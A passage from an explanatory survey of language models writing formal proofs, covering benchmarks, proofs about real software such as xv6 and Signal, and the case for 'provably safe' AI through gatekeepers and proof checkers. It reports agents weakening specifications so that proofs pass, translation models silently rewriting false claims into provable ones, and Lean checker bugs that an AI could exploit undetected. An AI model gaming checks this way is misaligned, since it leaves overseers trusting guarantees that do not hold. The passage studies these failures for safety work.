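Most of these benchmark tasks involve a single function. DafnyComp, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, uses programs with several functions and requires the model to write specifications as well as annotations. Models from that year verified 3.7 percent of these programs. Dafny's handling of calls helps explain the drop, since each specification must be strong enough for the function's callers and still provable from the function's body.

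Models write plausible specifications for small, separate problems. ScienceToStartup reports a 2026 evaluation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 percent of them, and 81.3 percent also passed CLEVER's scoring, which compares a specification with a reference version.

Much less published work pairs language models with Why3 or Frama-C than with Dafny or Lean. Bursuc and colleagues list one benchmark that includes Why3, VerifyThisBench (2025), in which a model must write the specification, code and proof together from an English description in each of 481 tasks. Why3 seems well suited to models in one respect, because a model could attempt the Rocq proofs that people otherwise have to write when the solvers fail.

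### Proofs about real software

The benchmark solutions are mostly under 100 lines long. In the autumn of 2026 several groups published proofs about software that people had written without verification in mind. All of the groups worked on the compiled machine code instead of the source, so their proofs hold even if the compiler has a bug. Proofs about machine code are far more tedious to write, but that matters less when models write them.

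Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that checks open-source code for crashes by feeding it enormous numbers of generated inputs. Small test programs pass each input to some of a library's functions. The project turned 239 of these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that the test program exits normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

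These guarantees have limits, some of which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes. The proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. The same library compiled for a laptop's x86 chip is different machine code and would need its own proof. Functions that no test program calls remain unproved. A library that never crashes would also pass even if it decoded every image wrongly.

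*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that testing with the generated inputs had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude proved a stronger kind of result as well, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published definition.

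A week later, the security firm Zellic announced a proof that covers a Linux process's entire execution of an x86 program. Leip (2026) notes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more widely used. The project combined frontier models with guidance from human experts.

In November, Google DeepMind turned to the security of the Signal messaging protocol, a property much harder to state than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the unmodified machine code of Signal's own library. Among other things, the proofs establish forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the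 agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that have not themselves been proved correct.

The best account of how people and models share such work comes from the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved the whole kernel correct against a detailed model of a RISC-V computer with eight processor cores, including interrupts and power failures. Their logic descends from Hoare's and repairs his composition rule for parallel programs. Each part of memory has one owner at a time. A proof about one core may rely only on facts about memory that the core owns, because no other core can make those facts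 false. Memory that several cores share has an invariant that every step by any core must preserve. A core that takes a lock owns the data it protects until the core releases the lock.

The main theorem guarantees that if the user types `echo hello world`, the system prints nothing except "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. Like a Hoare triple for partial correctness, the theorem would also hold for a system that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point out that one can confirm that xv6 produces output by running it and typing the command.

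The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the logic. The seL4 team had spent about 20 person-years on a kernel of similar size, though the two teams proved different theorems. xv6 has 6,657 lines of code and its proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4. The ratio is higher partly because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the agents write out steps that a person would leave to search commands, which save effort but are slow to run.

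The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in its `grep` program, which silently stopped searching when it reached a line of 1,023 or more bytes. Another bug could cause the system to lose track of disk space if two processes created and deleted files at the wrong moment. Two more were in the trusted description of the hardware, one in the RISC-V model and one in the tool that translates it into Lean.

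Claude Code wrote the proofs and helped with the intermediate specifications. Kaashoek and Zeldovich supplied the detailed overall plan and took a large part in designing the specifications and the layers between them. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper, which is over 45 pages long. Because failed proofs took little effort, they sometimes asked an agent to prove a specification they expected to be wrong, then corrected the specification based on where the proof failed. Whenever they changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours, a task they doubt any human expert would accept.

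The agents were less reliable when they could change the goal. Early in the project, each function's specification and proof shared a file, and agents would often alter the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved them into separate files so that it was clear which ones an agent could edit. They nearly missed a more serious fault in the proof that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it proved nothing about files saved before the power failed. The fault came up towards the end of the project, when they asked an agent to file away the finished parts and it replied that this proof was not finished. An agent had recorded the assumption in a design document, in a long list of details that neither researcher had read to the end.

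## From proved programs to proposals for provably safe AI

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents wrote a valid proof that relied on a wrong assumption about reboots. In a small operating system, such a mistake might cause someone to lose a few files. Some researchers want to use proofs to protect people from AI systems more capable than humans, where a wrong assumption could do far more damage.

### Proof-carrying code

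*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run only as software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in a 1998 thesis as a way to run programs from untrusted sources. The producer sends a proof along with the code. The recipient works out the verification condition for the code that arrived and checks the proof against it, so a proof about some other program will not pass. The recipient needs to trust only the checker, not the producer. The checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof language.

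Early proof-carrying code came with proofs of modest properties such as type safety. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the approach to hardware. Chips would run only code that came with a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would require a proof before acting. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this would work however intelligent the AI became, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible.

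A proof that an AI-written program is correct applies only to the program. If Claude writes a sorting program and proves it correct, for example, the proof doesn't show what Claude will do next. Hoare's division program has a short invariant, x = r + y·q, because the program follows a simple idea. A language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows how to derive comparable invariants from them.

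Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that people will generally deploy ordinary code with proofs rather than neural networks. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then turn these into proved code. A model could write the code itself, or a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first model's network. They concede that a model may need human-level general intelligence to express everything it knows as code, and some researchers think that waiting until then would be too late.

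### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose verifying an AI's outputs, so that the AI itself can remain a neural network that nobody understands. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it fails. A "gatekeeper" built this way lets an output through only if it passes the check.

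Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running a boiler. In the Hoare triple {P} S {Q}, the plan takes the place of the program S. The precondition P describes the boiler at the start, and the postcondition Q requires the pressure to stay below a limit. The verifier must then prove an implication, as Dafny does.

Hoare needed no separate world model, because a programming language's designers decide what `x := x + 1` does. Engineers have to find out by measurement what opening a valve does, and they can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety usually depends on the effects of those outputs.

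The argument that such a proof makes an AI system safe has four premises:

1. The specification expresses what people want.
2. The formal model matches the real system.
3. Someone, or some AI, can find the proof.
4. The checker is sound, along with the rest of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean.

### Does the specification express what people want?

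Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with help from AI. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested how well models write specifications alone. They gave models 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and asked them to write a precondition and postcondition for each in Verus.

One illustration is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the leftmost 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the returned position also accepts position 3, so a program that returns 3 would pass verification. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strict, because it excludes this valid list.

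A proof cannot reveal that a postcondition is too weak. As *VerusEval* (2026) explains, proving {P} C {Q} shows only that the specification allows everything the program C does. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of these tests used inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test on 77.8 percent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1 percent, and three open-weight models scored between 21 and 26 percent. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77 percent if the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs. Of 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification, it solved 153 in Python, so its difficulty was often in writing the specification rather than solving the problem. When asked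 to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

These models are no longer the newest, but better models alone may not solve the problem. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a test in which models received a requirement and incorrect code. A faithful specification should make Frama-C reject that code. GPT-5.5's specifications led to more rejections than the other two models' did, but only about a third of those specifications were correct. Its overall success rate was only slightly higher than theirs.

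A specification can also contain assumptions that nothing satisfies, which makes any conclusion provable, as with a triple whose precondition is impossible. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning to make each one false, then had eight systems translate both the original and altered versions into Lean. One step assumed that 3^x = 5 and reached the number 45, which the altered version changed to 51. One system, Kimina, translated the original correctly, with x as a real number, but made x a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

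Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". All four systems trained specifically for translation did it often, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. Their training had rewarded statements that Lean could prove. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less.

Software can catch some of these cases. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, prompted this check. Two of the theorem's assumptions could not both be true, but it had passed an earlier check that translated the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics to test whether it was faithful.

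People also have to read the definitions behind a specification, which can be numerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

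Harm is much harder to define than a finite group. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the wider world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it.

Supporters reply that a specification need not capture all human values. It can just name the states that a system must never enter. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This approach works well for access control, but it helps less with an AI that manipulates people, because nobody has shown how to write "does not manipulate" as a postcondition.

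### Does the model match the real system?

Models of software can be wrong too. In 2026 SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, published results from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which language models describe eleven real systems in the specification language TLA+. The benchmark splits recorded runs of each system into single steps and checks whether the language model's description allows each step.

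Leading models wrote almost perfect TLA+ syntax, but they averaged about 46 percent on conformance to the real systems and 41 percent on a separate test of whether the descriptions had the right safety properties. When asked to describe the Raft protocol as the database etcd implements it, Claude reproduced the version in the original Raft paper.

Another example is ZooKeeper, in which servers vote to elect a leader. Each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet's description kept the old votes as well, so a server could count votes that a real one would have discarded. In the description, a server also could not handle messages from a later election round, whereas a real server updates its round number and then handles them. A proof based on this description would be about a different election system from ZooKeeper's.

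Agents that can read the code and test their own work do much better. Specula, an agent from the same researchers, gets full marks on the current SysMoBench tasks. However, the benchmark can test only the steps that occur in the recorded runs, so one operation that never occurred in them was not scored.

Critics of both proposals object that a proof about the physical world applies only to a model of that world. With software, engineers can at least compare the model with the actual code. The critics cite the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail. The proof did not guarantee that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor in its computer would work.

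Biology is harder still, because predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body. In 2022, researchers were simulating 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Supporters reply that a DNA synthesiser needs only a proof that it will refuse to make certain known pathogens. That goal is realistic, but the proof would not cover pathogens that nobody has listed.

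Supporters also say that a world model can be accurate without being exact. It can bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value, and allow for several actions by a person without predicting which one they will take. Such a model has to be specific enough to be useful while remaining true. The invariant `r <= x` for the division program was true but too weak to be useful, and a model that allows for any human response to an AI could have the same fault.

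Dalrymple and colleagues would include the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37 percent after 1,000 steps. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to justify the value of ε with evidence from outside the proof.

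They also argue that any approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. They further argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict the outcome of only one plan, while a verifier's model has to cover every plan the verifier might approve.

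Nora Ammann directs a research programme on these ideas at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Her programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds monitoring while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they diverge. This protects against some modelling errors if the monitor detects the divergence in time and the backup can still recover.

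### Can anyone find the proof?

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said the two really hard steps were writing the code and writing its proof. Both have since become much easier, as the benchmark scores and the xv6 proof show.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that every safe system has a proof of its safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that holds in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated. But a proof that exists may be far too long to find. Dijkstra's multiplier had finitely many cases, but far too many to check one by one. A useful proof depends on a short reason why the system is safe, and a system can be safe without anybody knowing such a reason.

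Ammann doubts that anyone can find a conventional proof that a neural network controlling a power grid will keep it stable, and suggests searching for a certificate instead. One such certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as a system settles towards a stable state, much like the decreasing quantity in Floyd's termination proofs. An AI can search for such a function, and a checker can then confirm that it falls as required. The certificate would prove something only about the network's effect on a system for which engineers already have equations.

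### Are the checker and the rest of the trusted base sound?

In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that each allowed its kernel to accept a proof of "false", and therefore of anything. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), exploiting that bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The recommended procedure for suspicious proofs, which checks them separately with a tool called comparator, was unaffected.

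The other bug was more serious. On 25 July someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. It relied on a bug that made the kernel skip a type check for certain nested data types. According to Openwall's (2026) timeline, the bug came to light three days later, and Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. The bug could be exploited even through comparator, according to Lean's (2026) release note.

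An independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Using several checkers makes an accidental error much less likely to get through, but a determined adversary can look for a flaw in each.

Some proofs also rely on more than the kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof only a few lines long. It has Lean extract a piece of text at an impossibly distant position. Lean's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, these results "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem, follows from that contradiction. The trick needs a command called `native_decide`, which adds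 Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists this extra assumption when a user checks which axioms a proof uses. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

A verified program can also fail because of the code around it. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blog's author removed the proofs and had a Claude agent search the program for faults, using more than 105 million test runs.

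Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. It used a size written in the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program request an impossible amount of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, and the runtime set aside about 23 bytes for data that could be much longer.

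Faults in a checker are easier to recover from than faults in a specification. Once developers have repaired the kernel, users can recheck old proofs, as Openwall advises for security-critical work, but rechecking cannot reveal that a proof proves the wrong thing. Checker faults still matter because the proposals are meant to withstand AI systems that look for weaknesses. AI helped to find the first of the July bugs and the fault behind the fake Fermat proof, but a system trying to exploit such a bug would not report it.

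### How ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple originally directed, is an attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to use that evidence to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

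In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a team that would train models for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The money went to open-source tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models with these tools, because a proof checker is harder to game than a set of test cases.

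ARIA then dropped the next round of its work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first focus. Technical progress was not the only reason, according to the ARIA *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than general-purpose chat, assuming that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA now considers that assumption false. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is an adviser.

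According to the May 2026 thesis, timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, mainly by securing software that attackers might target. This aim is much more modest than Tegmark and Omohundro's, since a verified firewall can keep an AI out of a water company's computers without making the AI itself safe.

Cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty with world models. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, covers only attacks that work by sending data to code running on hardware. It excludes tricking staff, badly configured systems and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing a secret. Engineers can describe code and hardware far more precisely than they can describe a human body. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost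 of cyberattacks. In HACMS, an earlier US military programme, verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood expert attackers.

ARIA acknowledges in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attacks, and the trusted base may contain false assumptions. It therefore planned for a separate team to attack the verified systems. In each eight-week cycle, builders have six weeks to write and verify a component, and the attackers then have a week to break it. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software to contain AI agents and code on millions of Android devices.

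Ammann's thesis also leaves open how much the work depends on the AI doing it. A checker protects only against bad proofs, but people also want AI to help with world models and specifications. The thesis therefore lists as an open question whether it is safe to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
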